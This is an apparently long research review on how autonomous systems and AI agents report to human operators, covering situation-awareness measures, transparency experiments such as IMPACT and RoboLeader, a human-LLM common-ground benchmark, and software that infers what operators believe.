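Suppose an aircraft reports two targets but has missed a third. One operator believes the report and has had a quiet shift. They rate their understanding at 6, demand at 2 and supply at 5, for a score of 9. A second operator has spotted the third target and is busy working out why the aircraft missed it. They give ratings of 5, 6 and 6, for a score of 5, which is four points lower than the score of the operator who wrongly believes there are two targets.

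*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and methods that test what people know. SART did correlate with confidence and workload. In one study, people with higher SART scores were more confident but gave less accurate answers. Success also affects the ratings, because people who did well tend to assume afterwards that they understood what was going on.

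Confidence is still worth recording if the researcher asks for it next to each factual answer, because an operator who is unsure whether there are two or three targets will probably check, while one who is certain there are two has no reason to.

Operators use the NASA-TLX questionnaire to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is a reasonable way to measure the workload a reporting method creates, but it doesn't measure how well operators understand the system. If a system never reports anything, operators might rate their workload as low because they don't know that anything has gone wrong.

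High workload doesn't reliably mean low awareness either. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles to inspect a space station. Awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. The researchers measured workload with ratings and with a second task, but for 30 per cent of participants neither measure correlated with awareness. For another 50 per cent, only one did. A designer who assumed that cutting workload had improved awareness would therefore be wrong about many individual operators, even if awareness had improved on average.

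Trust strongly affects whether people use a system, but it is an attitude that can be high or low for good or bad reasons. Suppose two operators of different aircraft each rate their trust in the aircraft's target counts at 6 out of 7. One aircraft counts correctly 95 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, so only the first operator's trust is justified. Trust can also fall as understanding improves. An operator who discovers that the aircraft has miscounted the targets knows more about it and will trust it less, so a researcher who used trust to measure success would record the discovery as a setback.

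Measuring satisfaction has the same fault. People may like a report because it is short, fluent or reassuring, and a false report can be all of these. Most of the commanders in the search-and-rescue experiment by Chakraborti and colleagues called the explanations helpful, which is evidence of what they liked. Their judgements of the routes were better evidence of what they understood.

Task performance is a better proxy, but an imperfect one. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. A capable aircraft can find every target even when its operator isn't watching the screen. Eye tracking can show whether the operator looked at the screen, but not how they interpreted it. The Air Inter captain, for example, read his rising airspeed but misunderstood the situation and reached for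 the airbrakes.

### Predicting the next action

Operators need a mental model mainly to predict what a system will do, so a researcher can test the model by pausing a simulated task and asking the operator for a prediction. Resuming the simulation then shows whether the prediction was right.

Asking operators to predict what a system will do is especially useful when the system learns. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who teaches a robot arm to assemble a chair by showing it how to insert one leg. The teacher doesn't know whether the arm has learned to insert the other legs or will break them, and watching it work shows only part of what it has learned. A researcher could present a new situation, such as a leg lying upside down, and ask the teacher what the arm will do. The review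 lists measuring this kind of understanding in real time as an open problem.

Easy questions can make the results meaningless. If a researcher stops the search flight 20 times and the aircraft flies straight on after 18 of the stops, an operator who always answers "straight on" scores 90 per cent but misses both turns. A better test stops the flight when the aircraft could plausibly do different things, such as at minute 120, and includes a comparison group that has seen only the flight plan.

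People can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose the aircraft will leave at minute 120 because it has found nothing. An operator who thinks it will leave then because it is low on fuel predicts correctly today, but will be wrong on the first flight where the aircraft finds a target. The researcher should therefore ask for the reason along with the prediction.

### Comparing mental models directly

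Psychologists who study human teams have tried to measure mental models directly. In a concept map, participants arrange terms such as wind, airspeed, fuel and search time, then draw and label the links between them. To measure how much two maps overlap, a researcher can divide the number of links they share by the number of distinct links across both. If an operator draws six links and a designer draws eight, with five in common, there are nine distinct links and the overlap is 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56.

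That number weights every link equally, so it is the same whether the operator left out a link that never matters or the one showing that the aircraft gives up speed to save fuel. Without the second link, the operator can't make sense of the aircraft's behaviour in a headwind.

Relatedness ratings replace the drawing with a questionnaire in which participants rate how closely each pair of terms is related. The researcher then correlates two people's ratings or uses software to turn each set into a network of the strongest links. Rating every pair is a lot of work for participants, because n terms make n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so ten terms need 45 ratings and twenty need 190. The ratings also don't show how the terms are related. Two people may both rate "headwind" and "fuel" as closely related, even if one thinks the aircraft speeds up in a headwind to keep its schedule and the other thinks it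 holds its speed to save fuel.

Both methods measure similarity, so two people with the same misconception get a high score. High similarity isn't always the aim either, as the example of the surgeon and the anaesthetist shows. An autopilot can't fill in a questionnaire, so the researcher usually has to compare the operator with the autopilot's designer, who may also be wrong about what it does. These methods suit training, where the aim is a lasting grasp of how the system works, but they reveal very little about whether the operator knows where the aircraft is now.

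### A benchmark for common ground

Researchers can also study understanding through conversation. As people build common ground, they settle on short names for things, ask fewer questions and make fewer corrections. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether the same thing happens between a person and a language model.

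The study used a puzzle adapted from research on human pairs. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them alike, and can't see the target. They exchange text messages until they agree that the Worker has recreated the pattern. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more that used the same pieces in new arrangements, which gave them a chance to develop a shorthand.

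Forty people in the UK took part, each with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a partner. Half played the Helper and half the Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board with each message from the Worker. The other Helpers received only the words. Poelitz and colleagues recorded whether the final pattern matched the target exactly, how many messages and words it took, and how each partner referred to the pieces. They also had GPT-5.2 label each message according to whether it presented a piece, asked for clarification, repaired a misunderstanding or accepted what the other had said.

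Pairs with a shared view got significantly more patterns exactly right, but neither group improved over the four puzzles, even though the same pieces kept coming back. Human Helpers in the shared-view group used fewer and fewer words as they went on. In studies of human pairs, shrinking messages are a classic sign of growing common ground, but here the patterns did not become more accurate as the messages got shorter.

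The pairs without a shared view are more worrying. Human pairs who lack one usually talk more to make up for what they can't see. These pairs used about as many words as the others, and they asked for clarification and made repairs less often. Most of their messages just accepted what the partner had said. Someone who read only the conversations might have concluded that these pairs understood each other best, although they made the most mistakes. A pair finished a puzzle by agreeing that they had solved it, so both partners had probably accepted many of the wrong patterns.

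The message logs show possible reasons why people stopped asking. One participant asked "is that right?" and GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board, then gave the next instruction. Another had to tell it to rotate the same piece in two successive puzzles. People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. Some began to call pieces by codes the model had introduced, such as "ID16", even though they then had to remember which piece each code referred to.

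Each combination of role and view had only ten participants, so the smaller differences may not replicate. Poelitz and colleagues stress that the results apply to GPT-4.1, and later models may handle corrections better. The benchmark measures whether the pair succeeds, but not what the person thinks the model has understood, so a failed puzzle can't show whether the person misjudged the model or both misjudged the pattern. The task is also short and keeps both partners busy throughout, while a supervising operator may go an hour without a message.

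### A test of five ways of reporting

No existing measure covers everything that the three views of reporting disagree about. Swaminathan and colleagues plan a user study, but it would compare selective reporting only with a system that reports every slight deviation, which is an easy baseline to beat on workload. This report proposes the following design, which nobody has yet tried.

Each participant supervises four simulated search aircraft for an hour while sorting radio requests as a second task. Everyone has the same written flight plan and can open a live map and the camera images at any time. Everyone also has the same job, because Saner and colleagues found that how closely people's understanding of a situation matched was related to their position in the organisation. Participants are divided at random among five kinds of reporting:

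- No reports. Operators have only the plan, the map and the images.
- Periodic reports. Every ten minutes, each aircraft gives its position and current task.
- Full reports. Every ten minutes and after every change, each aircraft gives its actions, reasons and predictions, with the uncertainty.
- Selective reports. Each aircraft keeps an operator model and reports when the gap passes a threshold.
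- Plan plus departures. The operator and the aircraft first agree on priorities and on what counts as a departure, and the aircraft then reports only departures.

A system that reports selectively could fail because selective reporting is a bad idea or because the software guessed the operator's beliefs badly. To distinguish between these causes, a study could add a small group in which operators type in what they believe every few minutes, so the software doesn't need to guess.

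The researchers plant eight changes of plan, only four of which should affect what the operator does. They also plant six errors in the aircraft's records. Three are false entries, such as a count of two targets where there are three, and the others are incomplete, such as a record of a completed search that doesn't mention that cloud hid one corner of the area. The map or the images always contain enough evidence to reveal the error. Under selective or departure reporting, some errors will produce no message, because an aircraft sends no report when its records show that it finished on schedule. Finally, news arrives by radio that makes one aircraft's plan pointless, while the aircraft continues to follow it perfectly.

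The simulation freezes at ten random times. Each time, the operator answers one question about the current state, one about the aircraft's reasons and one about its next action, and rates their confidence in each answer. The researchers mark all 30 answers once against the aircraft's record and once against what is true in the simulation.

The other scores need some care:

- Errors caught should come with a count of correct reports that the operator wrongly challenged. Otherwise someone who challenges everything gets full marks.
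- The clock for intervention should start when the situation changes. If it started when the message arrived, a system that reported late would look fast. Operators who never intervene should stay in the analysis, with the time they had left as their score.
- Words read should include the briefing, and should leave out messages that the operator never opened.
- The second task shows whether a shorter report really frees attention for something else.

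The next table uses invented scores to compare two of the five groups when the second task is easy and when it is hard. In every case, the aircraft's record gives the right answer to 24 of the 30 questions and a wrong answer to the other six, one for each planted error.

| Second task | Reports | Words read | Answers matching the aircraft's record (of 30) | Answers that are true (of 30) | Errors caught (of 6) | Second-task score (of 100) |
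|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Full | 900 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 80 |
| Easy | Plan plus departures | 250 | 27 | 23 | 1 | 84 |
| Hard | Full | 400 | 18 | 16 | 1 | 55 |
| Hard | Plan plus departures | 250 | 25 | 21 | 1 | 75 |

When the second task is easy, operators understand the situation better with the full report than with the shorter one. They have time to read it, and the extra detail helps them spot errors. For example, an operator who knows that the area has six sectors may notice that the report lists five as searched. Operators with full reports catch four errors and end up with more accurate information than the aircraft has. Those with the shorter report agree with the aircraft more often, 27 times against 23, because they share more of its mistakes, so a researcher who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the shorter report was better.

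When the second task is hard, operators do better with the shorter report. Those who get full reports skip more than half of them and miss things that the briefing would have told them. They give five fewer true answers than the plan group and do much worse on the second task. The extra detail no longer helps them catch errors, because they aren't reading it.

Even in the easy case, the researchers must decide whether catching three more errors justifies 650 extra words and a four-point drop on the second task. It does if an error means leaving someone behind on a hillside, but not if it means searching an empty field twice. The researchers should decide how much each score counts before they see the results, because afterward they could choose weights that support whatever view they prefer.

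An hour is also too short to show whether operators learn to ignore the messages. The same people would have to return for several more missions, with fewer planted errors each time. Six errors in an hour would make operators suspicious, and their checking matters most after weeks in which every report has been true.

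## Whether more information helps operators or overloads them

Researchers have tested whether operators do better when a system shows them more, which is one part of the five-way test above, but nobody has run the full test. These smaller experiments usually compare people's decisions, awareness and workload across displays that reveal more or fewer of the SAT levels. In most of them, people made better decisions when they could see the system's reasons, and they didn't rate the task as harder. Adding still more information sometimes helped and sometimes undid the benefit.

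### Choosing between an agent's plans

The strongest results in favour of transparency come from IMPACT, the planning system for defending a coastal base. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended one. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. One display showed only the basic plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also showed what the agent was uncertain about.

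The agent recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants could therefore go wrong by rejecting a good recommendation or accepting a bad one. Bhaskara's (2017) review for the Australian defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, gives figures for both errors, which the last column below combines.

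| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | Correct choices per eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plans | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have made five correct choices in eight. With the basic display, participants did only slightly better. Seeing the system's reasoning helped them accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. The uncertainty information helped them reject bad recommendations but made no real difference to how often they accepted good ones. This fits the argument that operators need to see a system's reasoning because they may have information the system lacks.

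Participants did not report more workload or take longer to answer with the fuller displays. Mercado and colleagues concluded that transparency had improved performance without adding drawbacks.

A later experiment found that more transparency slowed responses slightly. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020) also compared basic information, reasoning, and reasoning with uncertainty. Its 53 student participants chose between plans from an agent that was again right five times in eight. They made more correct choices as transparency rose (F(2,104) = 10.31, where anything above about 3.1 would count as statistically significant), and their rated workload didn't change. Their responses were a few seconds slower, which hardly matters to someone who has two minutes to choose a plan but would matter more to a pilot in a fast descent.

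People may not like the display that helps them most. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, found that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could harm usability and trust. In a closely related 2016 experiment that Bhaskara reviews, participants accepted good recommendations most often with the display that included uncertainty, but gave it the lowest usability scores. It is unclear from the published results whether either difference was statistically significant. Still, a designer who chose between these displays by asking people which they preferred might well have picked the less helpful one.

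### Five words that help and five that hurt

Experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps one person manage a convoy, gave less encouraging results. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments with 60 people in each. Participants guided three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their command. RoboLeader suggested leaving the planned route six times in each half-hour mission. Two of the suggestions were wrong, and participants who had followed their commander's messages could tell which.

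In the first experiment, one group read only "Change to convoy path recommended." A second group also read the reason, for instance "Activity in area: Dense Fog." A third group read the recommendation, the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour. Each addition was about five words long.

In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the alternative route as well as the planned one. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer, because they covered every hazard and its weight. The table shows results averaged over three missions, with trust scored on a scale from 12 to 84.

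| RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted, experiment 1 (of 6) | Correct decisions, experiment 1 (of 18) | Trust, experiment 1 | Wrong suggestions accepted, experiment 2 (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 14.10 | 58.55 | 1.00 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 15.70 | 54.40 | 0.90 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14.70 | 61.60 | 1.50 |

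In the first experiment, people who saw only the recommendation accepted more than half of the six wrong suggestions. Six of the eight participants who accepted every wrong suggestion were in this group. Showing the reason as well cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, probably because people then knew what to check. If RoboLeader gives fog as its reason and the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared, a participant can connect the two. Without the reason, they have to remember every recent message and guess which one RoboLeader has not taken into account.

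Also showing the age of the information undid most of that improvement. Overload is a poor explanation for this, even though Wright and colleagues had predicted that more transparency would eventually overload people. The extra text was very short, and overall workload didn't differ significantly between the groups. If anything, people who saw the age of the information reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason.

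Wright and colleagues also offer a better explanation, that the age of the information was ambiguous. A participant who reads that a fog report is four hours old still has to guess whether the fog has lifted. The IMPACT display identified what was uncertain. It showed, for example, that the agent lacked information about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, so people could see which part of the plan might be wrong.

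The trust scores fit this reading. The group that made the best decisions trusted RoboLeader least, and the group that saw the age of the information trusted it most, although the agent was wrong equally often for everyone. The time stamp may have made the advice look well documented without helping anyone judge it. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a similar effect in a cancer-detection task, where people who were told how accurate the AI was did worse, which the researchers attributed to over-reliance on the AI.

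In the first experiment, people who saw the age of the information answered questions about the convoy's surroundings better than those who saw only the reason, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues suspect that they were watching the surroundings at the expense of the route decisions. A study that measured only this kind of awareness would therefore have favored the display that led to more of these errors.

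The second experiment suggests that showing hazards for both routes on the map can also reduce uncritical acceptance. With those hazards visible, even people who got RoboLeader's recommendation without its reasons accepted only one wrong suggestion in six, and adding the reasons made no significant difference. Those without the reasons took an average of about 10.8 seconds to reject a wrong suggestion, compared with 7.5 seconds in the first experiment. The two experiments used different participants, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a comparison within either one. But the results suggest that operators can check a system's advice by looking at the situation themselves, and that explanations matter most when they can't.

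Averages also hide differences between operators. In the second experiment, people with a smaller working memory, measured by how many letters they could recall while judging sentences, accepted more wrong suggestions. This suggests that a message that suits most operators may still be too much for some. But working memory explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in wrong acceptances, so it would be a poor basis for deciding which display each operator gets.

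Predictions can have mixed effects too. Bhaskara describes a 2015 experiment by Wright and others in which participants planned routes for a squad and a robot. Those who saw reasons used less fuel than those who saw only basic information. Those who also saw predictions of how each choice would affect the whole mission's resources used more fuel than the group with reasons alone, but less than the basic group. Battery use didn't follow the same pattern. Both groups with fuller displays spent longer at each checkpoint.

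### Watching a system that does not ask

Participants in the IMPACT and RoboLeader studies had to make a decision, but an operator supervising a search aircraft mostly watches it work on its own. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested a situation closer to this. In their study, 45 students watched the infantry squad's supply robot travel along a set path and answered questions about it.

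Boyce and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 15. The first group saw icons for the robot's current condition. The second also saw coloured zones on the map that showed what was helping or harming the robot, such as shelling or difficult ground. The third also saw the predicted state of the robot's resources at the end of the route and which zones were uncertain.

The three groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent on the questions that every group could answer from its display. A test of these questions together found a difference between the groups (p = .014), but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant. The results are therefore not good evidence that any of the three displays produced better awareness on these questions.

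That result is weaker evidence about transparency than it seems. Boyce and colleagues left out of this comparison the questions that the first group's display couldn't answer, because including them would have been unfair to that group. On one of these, why the robot's resources had fallen, the three groups scored 31, 86 and 79 per cent. The coloured zones clearly conveyed the information they were meant to. The comparison showed only that they neither improved nor harmed people's understanding of everything else.

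The predictions also had little chance to help, because none of the study's eight questions asked directly what condition the robot would be in at the end of the route. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display people found useful, 12 of the 15 in the third group named the current-status icons and nobody named the predicted ones. The participants may have ignored the predictions because they had no use for them.

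In a 2016 study of the same robot, which Bhaskara reviews, Selkowitz and others did ask people about the future, using SAGAT-style questions about the robot's condition, its reasoning and the likely results. People whose display included predicted outcomes understood the reasoning better than those who saw the reasoning without predictions. They also answered questions about the future better than people with either of the simpler displays. People whose display also showed uncertainty did not do significantly better than the other groups. Rated workload was much the same across all the displays.

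Trust also differed when people only had to watch. In Boyce and colleagues' study, only the group that saw the coloured zones trusted the robot more at the end than at the start, although the differences between individual groups were not significant. RoboLeader's reasons lowered trust, if they affected it at all. People watching the squad robot never had to approve a bad plan, whereas RoboLeader's users saw reasons that they knew were out of date.

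The most important evidence about autonomous systems comes from professional operators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale simulators of nuclear power plants. The first two experiments made small, local pieces of automation transparent, such as controllers and the interlocks that prevent unsafe actions, and crews performed better. In the third, automation took control of the plant to carry out whole procedures and showed its activity on separate displays, but this did not improve the crews' performance.

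Results from small devices may therefore not apply to AI agents. An operator who sees why a valve won't open can use that fact at once, but one who watches software carry out a long procedure has to follow its progress, notice wrong steps and decide whether to interrupt. The third experiment used trained crews in a realistic setting, which most of the favourable experiments didn't, though it doesn't show that explanations are useless to operators supervising long procedures.

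### What a message contains and when it arrives

Spoken messages interrupt people in a way that displays don't, so their content and timing matter more.

*Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo et al., 2015) studied spoken messages in a driving simulator. The car announced when it was about to brake by itself. Some drivers heard what the car would do ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and others heard both in one message.

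Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but also had more negative feelings.

The action message may have failed because it was nearly redundant. Drivers can feel a car braking, but they may not yet have seen the obstacle. If so, the experiment supports selective reporting, because the useful message was the one that gave drivers new information. But adding the apparently redundant action to the reason made driving safer still. Drivers may have learned from the combined message that the car was already dealing with the obstacle, so they didn't have to work out who should brake.

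Drivers' feelings about the messages matter as well as safety, because a driver who finds the messages unpleasant may turn them off and lose their benefit. One session in a simulator can't show how many people would do that after a month. The study also used sudden events and short messages, so it offers little guidance on how often a search aircraft should report during a quiet hour.

A group of experiments with a "synthetic teammate" looked at whether a machine should volunteer information or wait to be asked. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir and colleagues studied teams of three that flew a simulated drone to photograph ground targets. Each team had a pilot, a navigator who planned the route and a photographer. The teammates communicated by text, and each needed information from the others. For example, the photographer couldn't take a good picture unless the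 pilot flew at a suitable height and speed.

Two members of each team were ordinary participants, and only the pilot varied. In ten teams the pilot was a computer program that simulated human thinking, and in another ten it was a third participant. In the last ten it was an experimenter who had learned to send and ask for information at the right moments.

The teams with the computer pilot achieved about the same overall mission score as the teams of ordinary participants, but they processed targets less efficiently. The teams with the experimenter did best. Demir, McNeese and Cooke analyzed the same research in *Team Situation Awareness within the Context of Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2017) and found that teams with the computer pilot volunteered and requested less information than the human teams. Teams in which members volunteered more information tended to perform better and have better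 awareness.

The experimenter's advantage lay partly in timing, so it doesn't show that machines should simply talk more. A navigator who sends the next destination before the pilot has to ask saves a question and a delay. If the same message arrives three targets early, the pilot has to remember it or look it up again. The experimenter also knew the task far better than a new participant did, so some of the advantage may have had nothing to do with communication. Volunteering information was correlated with performing well, but this could be because capable teams found it easier to anticipate what others needed.

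These results are compatible with selective reporting and with short messages based on a shared plan, because those approaches also require the machine to recognise what its partner will need next. The results do count against a system that stays quiet until the operator asks, because the computer pilot's teammates, like the Air Inter crew, could only ask about gaps they had noticed.

### How far the evidence reaches

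Reviews of this research are cautiously favourable. Bhaskara examined the first five publications that had varied transparency at several levels and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding further information did not reliably improve it more. Three of the five measured workload, and none of those found an effect. Results for trust and usability were inconsistent, partly because the researchers had put different information at the "high" level of transparency.

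van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed a wider set of studies in safety-critical work. They found promising effects on awareness and performance without added workload, both when people responded to an agent's proposals and when they supervised it. The nuclear experiments are a reason to be less confident about supervision than about proposals.

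"Without added workload" also needs care, because a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. In Boyce and colleagues' study, the average NASA-TLX scores were 38, 37 and 41 out of 100. With 15 people in each group and scores that varied this widely, the study had a good chance of detecting a gap between two groups only if it was about 18 points or more. It could easily have missed a ten-point rise, and Boyce and colleagues say their results are best treated as a pilot for later work. The IMPACT experiments are better evidence because each person used all the displays and served as their own comparison.

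Experiments can also hide how reading takes time away from other tasks. Once a participant acknowledged a RoboLeader suggestion, the simulation paused until they had decided what to do, so they could study the message without missing a threat on the cameras. In a real convoy, the vehicles and the enemy would keep moving. Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had yet tested whether time pressure or extra work would weaken the benefits of transparency. Miller was worried about those conditions, and the participants in IMPACT did not face them either.

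Most of these experiments also used students, who had an hour or two of training and no experience of the work. Students may need reasons that an expert could supply from memory, and they may not know which details to skip. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic sample of 34 nautical navigators, who interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Professional navigators can judge whether a proposed turn makes sense at sea. However, interpreting a display still differs from standing a four-hour watch during which the system is almost always right.

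The agents in these experiments were wrong far more often than a useful product would be. IMPACT's agent failed in three of eight missions, and one in three of RoboLeader's suggestions was wrong. Participants had good reason to keep checking, yet some still accepted every wrong suggestion. Wright and colleagues note that consistent reliability encourages people to trust automation too much, so excessive trust is probably more common with reliable agents than it was in these short experiments. Explanations may also help less with reliable agents, because people who expect fewer mistakes have less reason to read them.

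These experiments mostly compare amounts of information, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence on the three views of reporting. Neither IMPACT nor RoboLeader tested leaving out what each participant was estimated to believe already, or compared a full display with a briefing followed by reports of departures from it. The experiments support the claim that operators should be able to see a system's reasons when they have to judge its proposals, but they don't show that the system should repeat those reasons throughout a mission.

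Few studies vary a message's length separately from its content. Displays that add reasons usually add words or symbols too, so researchers can't tell how much of the effect comes from the facts and how much from the extra reading. The RoboLeader experiments come closest to separating the two. In the first experiment, two additions of about the same length had opposite effects, so length alone probably didn't decide the outcome, though the experiment doesn't show what effect length has.

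Researchers could test this by writing each report in four versions. Two would give only the search aircraft's new arrival time, one in about ten words and the other in about thirty. The other two would add the reason for the delay, at the same two lengths. Operators would read the reports without pausing their work. If they did worse with the longer version of the same facts, the extra words would be the problem, and a designer could cut them without hiding anything. If they did worse without the reason, leaving it out to save time would have removed something they needed.

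## Whether a machine can tell what its operator believes

Leaving the reason out of a report does no harm if the operator already knows it. Software that reports selectively has to judge whether they do. It sends a needless message if it underestimates what the operator knows, and withholds a needed one if it overestimates. The Georgia Tech framework avoids this judgement by assuming that operators read and believe every message, so it overestimates what they know whenever they don't.

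Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of the software's messages that the operator needed, and recall is the share of needed messages that the software sent. Sending more messages usually raises recall and lowers precision. To improve both, the software needs better evidence about the operator, which can come from what they could have seen, what they do or what they say.

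### What the person could have seen

The simplest method uses fixed logical rules. If an object was in the person's view, the software assumes they know where it is. Otherwise, it assumes they believe the object is where they last saw it.

Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, tested such rules in a computer game where a person and a robot make soup together. The person could see only a half circle in front of their character. The software kept a map of the ingredients and dishes, worked out which had come into the person's view, and used this to estimate the person's beliefs. Every 30 seconds the game froze and asked the person two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was. The software answered the same questions from its estimate, and the researchers compared its answers with those of 30 people.

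Even with a full view of the kitchen, the software scored only 55 to 75 per cent on average for matching people's answers, with half a mark for a location that was nearly right. Software that assumed everyone knew everything would have done about as well, because the true state of the kitchen matched people's answers almost as closely. People had seen most of the changes that mattered but didn't always remember or understand them, and the software's rules didn't account for that.

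Given the same map and asked which answer the person would choose, GPT-4 did about as well as the handwritten rules. Using it saves a designer from writing a rule for every question, but it relied on the same record of what the person had seen, which could be wrong. When a person put a plate down out of the robot's sight, the robot's map still showed them holding it. The robot therefore estimated that the person believed this too, although they knew they had put the plate down.

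In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) moved from the flat game to a simulated house. A person returns home to find that most objects have moved, and walks through the rooms for about a minute with a robot following. The robot locates objects with a colour and depth camera. It uses the person's hips and shoulders to estimate where they are looking, because head direction is unreliable across a room, and works out which objects were in view and not blocked by a wall. If it loses sight of the person, it assumes they took a likely route to where they reappear and saw what they would have passed.

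The robot's estimate of where a person believed an object was differed from the person's actual belief by 0.356 metres on average. The error was almost the same, at 0.360 metres, when the robot had perfect information about the objects and the person's posture and route, so its vision didn't limit its accuracy.

The software did well, but the "person" was a simulated character who noticed every object in view and updated its beliefs by the same rule as the robot, so the test left out the inattention and forgetting that had made the rules fail in 2024. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, which could map objects and estimate a person's beliefs, but they reported no accuracy scores for it. They note that nobody has yet collected answers from real people in a household to test such estimates against. The software also needs a correct map at the start, and somebody has to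 tell it when objects enter or leave the house.

In a further test, the robot used a language model to choose which misplaced objects to mention before an activity such as making a sandwich. The researchers checked its choices against a list they had made by hand. When the model considered all the objects together, it found 86 per cent of the relevant ones, but 44 per cent of its alerts were needless. When it considered one object at a time, only 23 per cent of its alerts were needless, but it found only 41 per cent of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer the second version because they expect people to prefer fewer recommendations to wrong ones. That is sensible when the object is a misplaced spoon, but they also suggest using the method to warn factory workers about hazards, where missing more than half would be unacceptable.

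### What the person does

A person's actions can reveal a belief that can't be inferred from what they can see. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a heart operation. The team has to give protamine to reverse heparin, a drug that stops blood clotting. Protamine must be given slowly, because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee anaesthetist may expect to give it all at once, as teams do with heparin, and a sterile drape hides the mistake from the surgeon.

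The software starts with a probability for each possible belief and multiplies it by the probability of each action that a person with that belief would take:

P(belief | actions) ∝ P(belief) × P(action 1 | belief) × P(action 2 | belief) × …

Suppose the trainee is equally likely to have the right or the wrong idea. At each step before the injection, a trainee with the right idea speaks up 60 per cent of the time, and one with the wrong idea 30 per cent. The probability that the trainee has the right idea and says nothing for two steps is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. For the wrong idea, it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245. After two silent steps, the probability that the trainee has the wrong idea has therefore risen from 50 per cent to 0.245 ÷ (0.08 + 0.245), or about 75 per cent.

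The trainee had the wrong idea in 155 of 300 simulated operations. The software detected 119 of these cases (77 per cent) when the surgeon asked for protamine, which was early enough to prevent the error. It classified 66.3 per cent of all the operations correctly, which implies about 65 false alarms in the other 145, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when lives are at stake, but they were part of why Air Inter left out the warning system that might have saved its crew. The simulation also favoured the software by giving it the exact rules that generated the staff's behaviour, which nobody has for a real anaesthetist.

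Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, applied similar reasoning to real people. Teams of three searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft and left numbered markers to show which rooms held victims. One player had a key that swapped the meanings of markers 1 and 2, and the players did not know that their keys might differ. The software had to identify that player from what each player saw and which markers each placed. It averaged 65 per cent accuracy over 52 missions, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On 12 further missions it scored 41 per cent, while human observers scored 33 per cent, no better than chance. Twelve missions are too few to show that the software beat the observers, but the observers' result suggests that the task is hard for people too.

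The software made mistakes mostly when players rarely used the markers or invented their own meaning for them. A lack of actions is a serious problem for supervision, because an operator watching a search aircraft may do nothing for an hour, and this looks the same whether or not they know about a delay.

A system can be useful even if its estimates are imperfect. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested an AI coach on two online tasks that people performed with a robot partner they often couldn't see. The coach inferred where each partner was heading. It paused the task and recommended a better plan when the expected gain exceeded the penalty for interrupting plus a safety margin. In the first task, moving boxes, thirty people with the coach averaged 90.8 points, and thirty without it averaged 78.6. In the second, a flood rescue, people with the coach saved an average of 6.1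 of seven victims, and those without it saved 5.3. The coach interrupted an average of 3.9 times in the first task and 2.3 in the second.

However, the coach could see the whole scene and told people the best plan. The same advice at fixed intervals might have helped as much, so the experiment doesn't show how much the estimates contributed. The coach also inferred people's destinations, which are easier to tell from movement than their beliefs about a headwind.

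### What the person says

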